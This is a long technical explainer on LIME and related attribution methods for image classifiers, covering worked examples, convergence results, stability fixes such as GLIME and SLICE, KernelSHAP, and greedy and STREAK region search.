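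Default settings differ between implementations of LIME. The R version from tidymodels also draws 1,000 copies and removes regions with probability 0.5, but by default it fills the removed regions with grey and divides the image into 50 regions. A study that reports only "LIME with default settings" therefore can't be reproduced exactly.

### Weights for the two invented classifiers

With only four regions there are 16 masks, so LIME can be worked out by hand without sampling. If all 16 masks count equally and there is no penalty, the least-squares weight of a region is the average of f over the masks with the region minus the average over the masks without it. This holds because each region is present in eight masks and absent from eight, and the other regions appear in the same combinations in both groups.

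In the redundant example, f is 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.2 if C is present. With A present, f averages 0.7, and with A absent it averages 0.4, so A's weight is 0.30. B has the same weight by symmetry. C's weight is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20, and D's is 0. The average of f over all masks is 0.55, so the intercept is 0.55 − (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15.

For the whole image, the surrogate predicts 0.15 + 0.80 = 0.95, but the true value is 0.80. The variance of f over the 16 masks is 0.0775 and the surrogate accounts for 0.055 of it, which gives an R² of about 0.71.

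In the joint example, f is the sum of 0.7 if A and B are both present and 0.2 if C is present. It averages 0.45 when A is present and 0.10 when A is absent, so A's weight is 0.35. The weights of B, C and D are 0.35, 0.20 and 0. The intercept is −0.175, so the surrogate predicts a negative probability for an empty picture. For the whole image, it predicts 0.725 instead of 0.90. Its R² is about 0.70.

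These two sets of weights are almost the same, although one classifier needs only A or B and the other needs both. Neither the weights nor R² can be used to tell the two cases apart. The only clue is the linear model's prediction for the whole image, which is too high in the redundant example and too low in the joint one.

It is also risky to read a weight as the effect of removing a region. The introduction to LIME in its code repository recommends this reading for text, with the example that if two words have weights of 0.14 and 0.11, removing both should lower the probability by their sum. In the redundant example, this reading predicts that removing A lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, but the probability stays at 0.80. In the joint example, it predicts a probability of 0.55, but the true value is 0.20.

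A more local fit would correctly predict the effect of removing any one of these regions. If LIME used only the whole image and the four copies with one region missing, a linear model with an intercept would fit these five values exactly, and each weight would equal the drop from removing that region.

| Region | Redundant, all 16 masks | Redundant, single removals | Joint, all 16 masks | Joint, single removals |
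| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one region at a time separates the two classifiers clearly, but it gives A and B no weight in the redundant example, even though the 0.6 depends on having one of them. Masking half the picture shows that A and B carry evidence. The package's weak locality therefore makes it better at detecting duplicated evidence but worse at describing the effects of small changes to the image.

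### Choosing k regions

Finding the exact best linear model with at most k regions would require fitting a model for every set of k regions. Ribeiro and colleagues call this intractable and approximate the solution instead. LIME's reference manual lists three ways to choose the regions, all of which use the outputs already collected and so require no more forward passes.

"Highest weights" is the simplest method for selecting regions. The package fits a ridge regression with a small penalty of 0.01 to all the regions, keeps the k regions whose weights are largest in absolute value, and fits the model again with only those.

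Forward selection builds the set one region at a time. It first fits a model to each region alone and keeps the region with the highest R². It then tries adding each of the others, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has k regions. Choosing five of 60 regions takes 60 + 59 + 58 + 57 + 56 = 290 small regressions.

Lasso replaces the squared penalty with λ · Σ_j |w_j|, which makes many weights exactly zero. At a very high λ every weight is zero, and as λ falls, regions enter the model, usually one by one. The package follows this path and uses the lowest λ it finds that leaves at most k regions. Lasso also shrinks the weights of the regions it keeps, so a second fit without the Lasso penalty sets their final values. This procedure appears in the 2016 paper as K-Lasso.

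By default, the package uses forward selection when the limit is six regions or fewer and highest weights when it is larger. The default limit is 100,000, so an ordinary run keeps every region and picks the five to display after the fit. If the user instead limits the fit itself to five regions, the fit can select some with negative weights. The default display leaves these out, so the user may see fewer than five.

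In the redundant example, all three ways choose A and B when k is 2. This pair has a value of 0.6, whereas A and C together reach 0.8.

Forward selection makes the same mistake, even though it checks what each region adds to the ones already chosen. With A alone, R² is 0.29. Adding C raises it to 0.42 and adding B raises it to 0.58, so forward selection picks B. B makes no difference when A is visible, but it makes a large difference in the half of the masked copies where A is hidden. The final explanation always shows A, so B adds nothing to it.

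Coin-flip masks make the presence of one region almost independent of the presence of another, so the three methods should mostly agree on real images too. Changing the selection method won't fix the problem with redundant regions. In the joint example, all three methods also choose A and B, which is the best pair there.

LIME never runs the classifier on the set of regions it has chosen. Doing so would take one more forward pass after the first 1,000 and give f(S) for the explanation. In the redundant example, it would show the user that the chosen pair scores only 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the original image.

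### The guitar and the Labrador

Inception labelled the photograph "electric guitar" (0.32), ahead of "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate to each of these three classes, with k = 10. They showed the chosen regions on a grey background and judged all three cut-outs natural to a human eye.

The explanations look natural, but this is weak evidence that they are correct, because people judge it from the photograph and ten regions can cover most of an object. Ribeiro and colleagues do not give the classifier's probability for any of the three cut-outs. The picture also wasn't produced with the package's current defaults. An early blog post in LIME's repository shows it and says that the package could not yet explain image classifiers.

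### What the weights converge to

Two runs of LIME on the same image draw different masks and so give somewhat different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui asked what the weights would be with an unlimited number of copies. They prove that, without the ridge penalty, the weights settle around fixed limits as the number of copies n grows. Their proof guarantees an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − η, once n is of the order of

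d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

for a classifier whose outputs are probabilities, where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 · 10²⁷. The theorem establishes that the limit exists, but gives no reason to think that 1,000 copies are enough to get near it.

The limits themselves have an explicit formula. Let E be the average over random masks, and let

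α₀ = E[π], α₁ = E[π z₁], α₂ = E[π z₁ z₂].

These depend only on the number of regions and the kernel width. The limit weight of region j is

w_j = (1/c) · (s₁ · E[π f] + s₂ · E[π z_j f] + s₃ · Σ_{k≠j} E[π z_k f]),

with the constants

c = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁,

s₁ = −α₁,

s₂ = ((d − 2)α₀α₂ − (d − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁) / (α₁ − α₂),

s₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂).

The formula compares the classifier's average output when region j is visible with its average output overall. The last term corrects for the slight dependence between regions that arises when some copies get more weight than others.

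For a very wide kernel, every copy counts equally and the formula becomes much simpler:

w_j = 2 · (E[f | region j present] − E[f]).

For A in the redundant example, this gives 2 · (0.70 − 0.55) = 0.30, as before. With 60 regions, the default kernel barely changes the average number of visible regions, so the simple version should be a good guide to the default weights too. It also shows how similar LIME is to RISE, which uses such averages directly as its scores. If RISE used LIME's coin-flip masks, it would rank the regions in the same order as wide-kernel LIME, without fitting a model.

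The limit weights are also linear in the classifier. If f is the sum of two functions, each region's weight for f is the sum of its weights for the two functions. The class probabilities always add up to 1, and a constant function gives every region a weight of zero, so by linearity a region's weights over all the classes add up to zero.

### Shapes that span several regions

Garreau and Mardaoui then apply the formula to a classifier simple enough to check. The classifier returns 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The image is in greyscale and the fill is black, so hiding any part of the shape makes the output 0.

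If the whole shape lies in one region, that region gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0, which is the right answer. If it spans p regions, each of them gets about

1/2^(p−1)

when the kernel is wide, and the other regions get about 0. They confirmed this on a handwritten digit with five runs of 1,000 copies for each way of dividing the shape.

This rule and linearity together explain the weights for both invented classifiers. In the joint example, the 0.7 depends on a shape that spans A and B, so each gets 0.7 · 1/2 = 0.35. In the redundant example, "A or B" equals "A" plus "B" minus "A and B", so the weight of A is 0.6 · (1 + 0 − 1/2) = 0.30.

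Garreau and Mardaoui find the result reassuring because LIME picks out exactly the regions that contain the shape. This is fair when the shape spans few regions, but each additional region halves the weights. Each region gets a weight of 0.06 if the shape spans five regions and 0.002 if it spans ten, although hiding any one of them would take the output from 1 to 0. Sampling noise in real weights can easily hide values this small. A slightly misplaced border can also halve the weight of the region that holds nearly all of the shape, because a region counts even if it contains only a few of the shape's pixels.

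Real classifiers are usually less strict than this and can recognise a dog with an ear missing. But the calculation shows that a low weight can mean either that the region doesn't matter or that it matters only together with many others.

### The link to integrated gradients

The other classifier that Garreau and Mardaoui solve completely is linear in the pixels: it multiplies each pixel value x_u by a fixed number λ_u and adds up the results. LIME's limit weight for region j is then

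w_j = Σ_{u in region j} λ_u · (original value of u − fill value at u),

for any kernel width. This is exactly the change in the output when the region is replaced by its fill. A region that already looks like its fill gets no weight, however large its λ_u. In their test on a handwritten digit with black fill, the classifier's multipliers were high in the lower right corner, but the region there was black to begin with and its weight was zero.

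A neural network isn't linear, but the same formula can be used with a linear approximation of it. A single gradient approximates the network poorly because the output can change unevenly between the photograph and the fill. Garreau and Mardaoui fade the photograph into its fill in 20 steps, compute the gradient at each step and use the averages in place of λ_u. Summing over a region's pixels then gives the region's total under integrated gradients, an established gradient method. So for a smooth classifier, LIME and integrated gradients should highlight similar regions.

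The test compared the two methods' top five regions on 1,000 images per network. The score is the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Lists that share three of their five regions score 0.43, and lists that share two score 0.25. Two random lists from 60 regions would score about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Overlap of top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer | CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
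| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 0.42 |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 |

The overlap is far above chance in every case, but it falls as the networks get larger. For Inception V3, the two methods usually agree on two or three of the five regions. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the differing regions are often near each other, and that the weights are quite different even where the lists overlap.

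Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right, and the researchers did not test whether the gradient version explains the networks as well as LIME does. Even a user with access to the gradients can't always use it in place of LIME, because it fails for classifiers whose output changes in jumps. For example, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give every region a weight of zero, while LIME would still work.

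## Why repeated LIME runs disagree and how to steady them

Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs on the same photograph can highlight different regions. Drawing more masked copies reduces this variation but does not correct errors that all the runs share. For example, when an object spans ten regions, LIME gives each one a tiny weight.

The choice of fill also makes a difference that more copies can't remove. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) ran LIME with five flat colours and with each region's average colour, and compared the top-ranked regions. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the overlap stayed below 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the mismatch was random variation, because the paper's settings made LIME unusually noisy, for reasons explained below.

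### The size of the random variation

For coin-flip masks there is a simple estimate of the random part. Let s be the typical size of the surrogate's errors on the masked copies, and n the number of copies. If all copies count about equally, as they nearly do with the package's defaults, each region weight typically misses its limit by about

2s/√n.

In the redundant example s is 0.15, so with 1,000 copies A's weight is within about 0.01 of its limit, 0.30. But B's weight has the same limit, so if the user asks for the single most important region, A comes first in about half the runs and B in the other half, however many copies LIME draws. A photograph with 60 regions can have many such near-ties, and then small errors in the weights can change the top five.

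If s is 0.2 on a real image, the typical error with 1,000 copies is about 0.013. That is small enough to detect the weight of 0.06 that LIME gives each part of a five-region shape, but not the 0.002 it gives each part of a ten-region shape. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. The less linear the classifier is, the larger s gets, so a poor surrogate fit and unstable weights tend to go together.

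### A guarantee that asks for more copies than exist

Garreau and Mardaoui prove a bound that is much stronger than this estimate, since it holds for every classifier. The number of copies it requires grows as d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) for d regions and a kernel width of ν, with a constant of 2²¹ in front in their proof. For 100 regions, the default width of 0.25, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 10⁵¹ copies. There are only about 10³⁰ different masks for 100 regions, so running the classifier once on each would give the limit exactly, with far fewer forward passes than the bound requires.

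The number is so large because the proof assumes the worst case at several steps. It allows for every copy being as far from the original as a completely covered picture, whose closeness is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, although the typical closeness is about 0.5. This leads to the factor e^(4/ν²), which is the eighth power of e⁸ at the default width. An infinitely wide kernel would remove that factor, but the bound would still require 2 · 10²³ copies. By the simple estimate above, a few thousand copies would give roughly the same accuracy if s is 0.2, so the bound doesn't help in choosing n.

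Some methods choose n from the data instead. S-LIME, one of the variants surveyed in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs by drawing more until a statistical test is satisfied. Tan and colleagues note that this can take much more computing time.

### Nearly every copy shows half the picture

More copies also don't make LIME more local, because almost none of them are close to the original image. With 100 regions, each kept or hidden by a coin flip, about 96% of the copies keep between 40 and 60 regions, and the chance that a copy keeps 90 or more is about 10⁻¹⁷.

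The easiest change is to keep each region with a higher probability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) uses LIME with 1,200 copies per image and a probability of 0.7, and measures the surrogate fit for each image before interpreting the result. With 100 regions, a typical copy would then have 70 visible regions instead of 50. Still, only one or two copies in a million would have 90 or more.

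Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) show in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* how the concentration around one half can ruin an explanation. They divided a photograph of a hyena, which the classifier recognised with a probability of 0.995, into 50, 100, 150 and 200 regions, and drew 1,000 copies each time. With 50 regions, the classifier's outputs varied enough for LIME to single out a few regions. As the number of regions rose, the range of outputs narrowed, and the region weights became tiny and nearly equal.

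This makes sense because the share of regions that stay visible varies less when there are more regions. Its standard deviation is about 7 percentage points with 50 regions and 3.5 with 200. Smaller regions also make it less likely that a large part of the animal stays intact.

Their remedy is stratified sampling, which they adapted from a 1972 formula for Shapley values (explained below). For each copy, the program draws a random number q between 0 and 1, then keeps each region with probability q. This makes every number of visible regions, from none to all d, equally likely. The original LIME paper used a similar scheme, but the Python package abandoned it.

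Rashid and colleagues then add a correction so that the new scheme doesn't bias the weights. They multiply the closeness of a copy that keeps m regions by

(d + 1) · C(d, m) / 2^d,

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m regions from d. This is the probability of m visible regions under coin flips divided by their probability under the new scheme. For 100 regions the factor is about 8 for a copy that keeps 50 regions and about 10⁻¹⁵ for one that keeps 90. The program therefore draws copies close to the original and then gives them practically no influence on the fit. By this formula the weights have the same limit as with coin flips, so the correction gives up most of the locality that the sampling had gained.

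The test used 150 ImageNet images, each divided into regions in four different ways, with ten runs per method. Rashid and colleagues present the results as scatter plots without summary statistics. Stratified sampling produced a wider range of outputs, more variation among the region weights relative to their mean, and on average a higher R². The two methods gave similar explanations when the outputs from coin-flip sampling already varied enough.

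None of these measures tests whether repeated runs agree. The wider range of outputs comes from sampling nearly full and nearly empty pictures. With 200 regions, the surrogate has 201 numbers to estimate, but the correction leaves only about 140 of the 1,000 copies with much influence. This makes the fit noisy, and noise increases both the variation among the weights and the R². The hyena example is better evidence for the method, because the average of ten runs highlighted the same part of the picture for all four divisions.

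### When the ridge penalty takes over

Tan and colleagues blame LIME's instability on the combination of the closeness factor and the ridge penalty. They measured closeness with the L2 distance, as the original paper recommends for images. A copy with r missing regions then has a closeness of

exp(−r/ν²).

At a width of 0.25, each missing region divides the closeness by e¹⁶, or about 9 million. With 20 regions, a typical copy has a closeness of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The surrogate's errors on such copies add almost nothing to the loss, while the penalty stays at full strength and pulls all the weights towards zero. The top-ranked regions then depend on the few copies that happen to have the fewest missing regions.

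This diagnosis seems right for the L2 distance but doesn't apply to the cosine distance, which is the package's default. With the cosine distance, a half-covered copy has a closeness of 0.50 and the penalty is negligible, as Garreau and Mardaoui also argue. Anyone who switches the package to the L2 distance should therefore widen the kernel too.

GLIME's remedy is to build the closeness into the sampling. Its binomial version keeps each region with probability

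1 / (1 + e^(−1/ν²))

and counts all the copies equally. Tan and colleagues show that it has the same limit as LIME, and prove that a number of copies of the order of d⁵ · e^(4/ν²) is enough, up to smaller factors. Their corresponding bound for LIME contains 2^(8d). Comparing two upper bounds can't prove that one method is faster, so the experiments matter more.

The study ran each method on 100 ImageNet images with ten random seeds and compared the top 20 regions, using the same overlap score as Garreau and Mardaoui. With the L2 distance and a width of 0.25, LIME scored only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. Two random lists of 20 regions from an image with 40 would score about 0.33. The binomial version scored much higher at that width. The table's scores come from the study, and its probabilities come from the formula.

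| Kernel width | Probability of keeping a region | Overlap, 128 copies | Overlap, 1,024 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The runs in the first row agree because the formula almost never removes a region at that width. A thousand copies of a 40-region image would nearly always all be identical to the original photograph. Such copies carry no information about any region, so agreement between these runs is worthless.

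The last row is more useful because it's close to the package's default, which uses coin flips and weights all the copies about equally. A score of 0.661 means that two lists of 20 share about 16 regions. Ordinary LIME with 1,000 copies probably scores about the same, which is far from perfect but much better than 0.4.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the photograph instead of covering regions, so it needs no fill. It scored between 0.87 and 0.92 at every width. However, it measures how the output responds to small disturbances, so it doesn't show what happens when a region is missing.

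### Choosing neighbours, adding a prior and dropping unstable regions

Neighbouring regions often belong to the same object, which random masks don't take into account. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) replaces them with a fixed list of masks. The method, MPS-LIME, links every two regions that touch and then finds cliques, groups in which each region touches all the others. Each copy shows a clique of one, two or three regions, and the fill covers the rest. For 60 regions this gives roughly 350 copies. Because the list is fixed, repeated runs on the same division of the image give the same explanation.

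In the joint example, if A and B touch, one of the copies shows only this pair and reveals the 0.7. But no copy shows more than three regions, so the method never shows the classifier a whole object that spans ten regions.

On six images and an Inception network, the surrogate from Shi and colleagues had an R² between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.35 to 0.74 for LIME's. For a photograph of a chameleon to which the network gave a probability of 0.99, LIME's surrogate predicted 1.63 and theirs predicted 0.98. The R² values aren't really comparable, because each method computed them on its own altered copies of the image. Shi and colleagues used copies with only one to three visible regions, which are about as far from the original as possible, so they gained stability by giving up locality.

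*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) changes the surrogate but not the masks. It starts from prior beliefs about the region weights, for example from another explanation method, and combines them with the estimates from the masked copies. The prior counts more when there are fewer copies. Runs that share a strong prior will agree more, whether or not the prior is right. Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME's explanations are more consistent, less sensitive to the kernel and more faithful than LIME's. The prior can come from Grad-CAM, but that method needs access to the network's internal layers, so a user who can only query the classifier has to find another prior.

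SLICE deals with regions whose weights change sign, so that one run counts them for the class and the next counts them against it. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, start with one collection of masked copies, draw 10,000 random resamples from it and fit a surrogate to each. This is the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate random variation without collecting new data. If a region's weight is positive in a share p of the fits, its sign entropy is

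−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if it is positive half the time. The method drops every region with an entropy above 0 and repeats the process until the remaining ones are stable.

SLICE also blurs removed regions instead of filling them as LIME does. It picks the blur strength that gives the surrogate the best fit after a penalty for the number of regions. The blur mixes each pixel only with those in a 5 by 5 square around it, so a removed region can still be recognisable.

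Bora and colleagues compared SLICE with LIME and BayLIME on 100 images, running each method 20 times per image with Inception V3 and ResNet50. SLICE was clearly the most consistent on their measure, which combines sign changes with agreement between the rankings. The ranking part depends mostly on whether the same region comes first. When they tested SLICE's two changes separately, the blur alone gave most of the improvement. A weak blur changes the picture less, so the outputs vary less from copy to copy. According to the simple estimate of the random error, this should make the weights steadier.

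SLICE also scored better on insertion and deletion, but its median gains over LIME were at most 0.01. BayLIME, with Grad-CAM as its prior, trailed SLICE on insertion by more than ordinary LIME did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that BayLIME is more faithful than LIME.

Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the work and added a third image collection. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed that it is more faithful, because LIME's regions often overlapped more with the outlines of the objects. This overlap is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on the background. They also propose GRID-LIME, which uses a grid and, in their own tests, improves stability without much extra computation.

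### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. For an image, start with every region covered and reveal the regions one at a time in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the probability when it appears, over all possible orders:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ),

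where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain region j.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, from 2017, obtains these values by fitting a linear surrogate to masked copies, just as LIME does. Tan and colleagues show that the two differ only in the penalty, which KernelSHAP leaves out, and in how much each copy counts. A copy that keeps m of d regions counts in proportion to

(d − 1) / ( C(d, m) · m · (d − m) ).

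The formula is infinite when m is 0 or d, so the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on the fully covered picture and on the original. The region weights therefore add up to the difference between the classifier's probabilities for those two pictures.

A program can draw the copies in these proportions and then weight them equally. With 100 regions, about 29% of the copies would keep at least 90, about 29% would keep at most ten, and only 8% would keep between 40 and 60. KernelSHAP thus uses many copies close to the original, which coin flips almost never produce, and just as many nearly blank ones, where the fill can easily determine the label.

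The difference matters most for shapes that span many regions. If the classifier needs all p regions of a shape, each gets a Shapley value of 1/p, compared with LIME's 1/2^(p−1). For ten regions, that is 0.1 instead of 0.002, which is large enough to detect despite the random error. The same figures apply when any one of the p regions is enough.

For the two invented classifiers, KernelSHAP gives the regions the same weights as LIME did when it counted all 16 masks equally, with A and B at 0.30 each in the redundant example and 0.35 each in the joint one. The surrogate now predicts the right probability for the whole image, 0.80 in the redundant example and 0.90 in the joint one. But this removes the only sign that A and B overlapped in one example and cooperated in the other, which was LIME's wrong predictions for the whole image.

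When an image has too many regions to test every mask, KernelSHAP still uses randomly masked copies, so its weights also vary between runs.

### Repeating the run

To check stability, a user can run the explanation ten times with different random seeds and compare the top k regions in each of the 45 pairs of runs. Every run has to use the same division of the image. Quickshift, the algorithm that divides the image, is partly random, so Tan and colleagues fixed its seed separately.

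The average overlap is hard to interpret without the score for random lists, which depends on k and the number of regions. A score of 0.4 would be fairly good for the top five of 60 regions, where random lists score 0.05, but poor for the top 20 of 40, where they score 0.33.

The user can also count how often each region makes the list. If four regions appear in all ten runs and the fifth changes from run to run, the four are a stable explanation and the fifth place is a near-tie. If hardly any region appears every time, the user can repeat the test with four times as many copies, which should halve the random error. Overlap that stays low after that suggests many near-ties or weights too small to measure. High overlap only means that the runs are close to their common limit. It also helps to check the surrogate fit, because runs on copies that barely differ from one another can agree perfectly.

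The bootstrap can estimate the variation between runs from a single run with less computation, because refitting the surrogate to resampled copies takes no new forward passes. A user who has already done ten runs with 1,000 copies each can fit one surrogate to all 10,000 copies instead of picking one run. The combined fit has about a third of the random error of a single run.

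## Searching for the set of regions directly

A direct search runs the classifier on candidate explanations instead of using a surrogate. It compares their values f(S) and returns the best set of at most k regions it has found.

### Greedy search

Greedy search builds the set one region at a time, as LIME's forward selection does, but it compares sets by f(S) instead of by the fit of a regression. It starts with the best single region and repeatedly adds the best remaining one until it has k regions. For 30 regions and k = 5, this takes 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140 forward passes, compared with 142,506 for trying every set of five.

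The gain from adding region u to the set S is

f(u | S) = f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S).

Here is the search on the two invented classifiers with k = 2.

| | Redundant example | Joint example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values of A, B, C, D alone | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0 |
| First choice | A (tied with B) | C |
| Gains in the next step | B 0, C 0.2, D 0 | A 0, B 0, D 0 |
| Greedy result | {A, C}, value 0.8 | C and any other region, value 0.2 |
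| Top two LIME weights | {A, B}, value 0.6 | {A, B}, value 0.7 |

Greedy search handles overlap well because it measures B's gain with A already visible, and that gain is zero. It handles cooperation badly. In the joint example, neither A nor B raises the value alone, so the search takes C first, and then no single region adds anything. With a budget of three, the outcome depends on how the program breaks this tie. If it takes A next, adding B raises the value to 0.9, but if it takes D, the value stays at 0.2.

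Because f is not monotone on a real network, every remaining gain can also turn negative before the set has k regions. It is therefore sensible to store the best set found during the search.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

A set function is submodular if the gain from adding a region never increases as the set grows. In symbols, f(u | S) ≥ f(u | T) whenever S ⊆ T and u ∉ T. The redundant example is submodular because A adds 0.6 on its own and nothing once B is in the set, while C always adds 0.2. The joint example is not, because A's gain rises from 0 to 0.7 once B is in the set.

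For a monotone submodular function with no negative values, choosing k regions greedily gives at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value that any k regions can give. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978, and Elenberg and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general.

For the proof, let OPT be the value of the best set, and let S be the set greedy search has chosen so far. Adding all k regions of the best set to S would bring the value to at least OPT, because f is monotone. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain. So at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap between f(S) and OPT, and greedy search picks a region that does at least as well. Each step shrinks the gap to at most (1 − 1/k) of its size, so after k steps less than 1/e of the original gap remains.

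The submodularity ratio γ measures how far a function falls short of this condition. Elenberg and colleagues define it as

γ = min over L and S of [ Σ f(u | L) ] / f(S | L),

where the sum runs over the regions u that are in S but not in L, and f(S | L) is the gain from adding all of them at once. L may have up to k regions and S may add up to k more, and 0/0 counts as 1. The ratio asks how much of a group's joint gain its members show when the search tests them one by one. In the redundant example γ is 1. In the joint example, taking L as empty and S as {A, B} gives (0 + 0)/0.7, so γ is 0.

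With γ included in the proof, each step closes at least γ/k of the gap, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is 39% for γ = 0.5 and zero for γ = 0. Because γ is a minimum over all pairs of sets, one object that raises the score only when two of its regions are both visible can bring γ close to zero, even if no other regions interact this way. Computing γ for a real photograph would also take far more forward passes than greedy search.

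### STREAK

STREAK processes the regions one at a time and keeps or discards each one before moving to the next. Streaming algorithms like this one come from work on data sets too large to hold in memory.

The rule for keeping a region uses a threshold τ. If the set S still has fewer than k regions, the next region u joins it when

f(u | S) ≥ τ/k.

A set that fills up this way has a value of at least τ, since each of its k regions added at least τ/k. If τ is too low, the set fills up with the first regions that help a little, and if τ is too high, the set stays almost empty.

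The right τ depends on the best possible value, which is unknown in advance, so STREAK builds one set for each of many thresholds in parallel. The thresholds are the powers (1 − ε)^i that lie between (1 − ε)m/(9k²) and mk, where m is the highest value of any single region so far and ε controls the spacing. When a better single region arrives, m increases, and STREAK drops some of the lowest thresholds and adds higher ones. Adding a threshold late loses nothing, because every earlier region would have fallen short of it. At the end, STREAK returns the best of these sets, or the best single region if that is better.

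Suppose the regions in the redundant example arrive in the order D, C, B, A, with k = 2. Two thresholds are enough to show what happens.

| Arriving region | τ = 0.3 (must gain 0.15) | τ = 0.6 (must gain 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | gains 0, rejected | gains 0, rejected |
| C | gains 0.2, kept | gains 0.2, rejected |
| B | gains 0.6, kept | gains 0.6, kept |
| A | set already full | gains 0, rejected |
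| Result | {B, C}, value 0.8 | {B}, value 0.6 |

STREAK would return {B, C}, one of the two best pairs. In the joint example, it returns only C, with a score of 0.2, regardless of the order in which it sees the regions. Adding A or B doesn't raise the score unless the other is already in the set, so neither ever passes a threshold.

A single pass over the regions can still require many forward passes. With k = 5 and 30 regions, a fine spacing of ε = 0.1 needs about 68 thresholds and up to about 2,000 forward passes, while a coarse spacing of ε = 0.75 needs six or seven thresholds and up to about 200. The real number is lower, because thresholds that currently hold the same set can share a forward pass, but plain greedy search needs only 140. Elenberg and colleagues found STREAK about ten times faster than LIME's variants on Inception V3, but did not compare it with plain greedy search.

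The benefit of this design is clearer in the paper's other experiment, which selects features for a regression from 4,692 candidates. With k = 80 and ε = 0.75, STREAK took about 5% of the time that a swapping algorithm took with k = 40. In some settings STREAK fitted more regressions than the swapping algorithm and still finished sooner, because most of its regressions had few features. Image classification doesn't allow this saving, because a forward pass takes as long with one visible region as with five.

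### What the theory of STREAK covers

For a monotone function with submodularity ratio γ, and regions in random order, Elenberg and colleagues prove that the expected value of STREAK's set is at least

(γ/2) · (1 − ε) · (√(2 − e^(−γ/2)) − 1)²

times the best value. Even at γ = 1, with ε close to 0, this comes to only about 0.016. At γ = 0.5 it is about 0.003.

A simple argument gives a better guarantee than these numbers. The individual values of the k regions in the best set add up to at least γ times the set's joint value, so the best single region alone reaches at least γ/k of the optimum. For k = 5 and γ = 1, that is 0.2. The theorem improves on this bound only for budgets of 62 regions or more, which is too many for a useful explanation.

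Elenberg and colleagues call the weak bound at γ = 1 "solely an analysis issue", and they seem to be right. For a submodular function with τ = OPT/2, the set's value is at least OPT/2 if it fills up. If it doesn't, each region of the best set that was left out would have added less than OPT/(2k) when it arrived. By submodularity, it would add no more to the final set, so the missing regions together would add less than OPT/2, and the set again has at least half the best value. At worst, STREAK's spacing of thresholds multiplies this bound by 1 − ε.

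Without submodularity this argument fails, since a region that STREAK rejected early may become valuable later. The paper's impossibility result builds on this. It uses k elements of type u, k of type v and a large number of useless ones, with

f(S) = min(2 · (number of u's) + 1, 2 · (number of v's)).

The ratio γ of this function is at least 0.5. Every set has value 0 until a v arrives, so the algorithm can't distinguish the u's from the useless elements. If all the v's come last, an algorithm with little memory has already discarded most of the u's, and v's without u's are worth only 1 out of a possible 2k. Elenberg and colleagues conclude that when the elements arrive in the worst order, no streaming algorithm whose memory grows more slowly than the input can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum. Such algorithms do exist for submodular functions.

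This matters little for images. A program can easily store 30 regions, shuffle them and go over them again, and the theorem doesn't apply to algorithms that make several passes.

More seriously, the positive result doesn't apply to images either. Elenberg and colleagues say that f, for a black-box classifier, is in general neither monotone nor submodular, and even their definition of γ assumes a monotone function. They still found that STREAK's explanations of the flower classifier looked good, but this means the support for using STREAK on images is entirely experimental.

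### Scoring a set from both sides

Greedy search fails in the joint example because it only asks what a region adds to a covered picture. Hiding A from the full picture would have shown at once that it matters, since the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2. The two-sided score combines both tests. With U as the set of all regions, it is

F(S) = f(S) + f(U) − f(U ∖ S).

The first term is the probability when only S is visible. The other two give the drop in probability when S is hidden. Each evaluation takes two forward passes, so ranking all d regions by greedy search takes d(d + 1) passes, or 10,100 for 100 regions.

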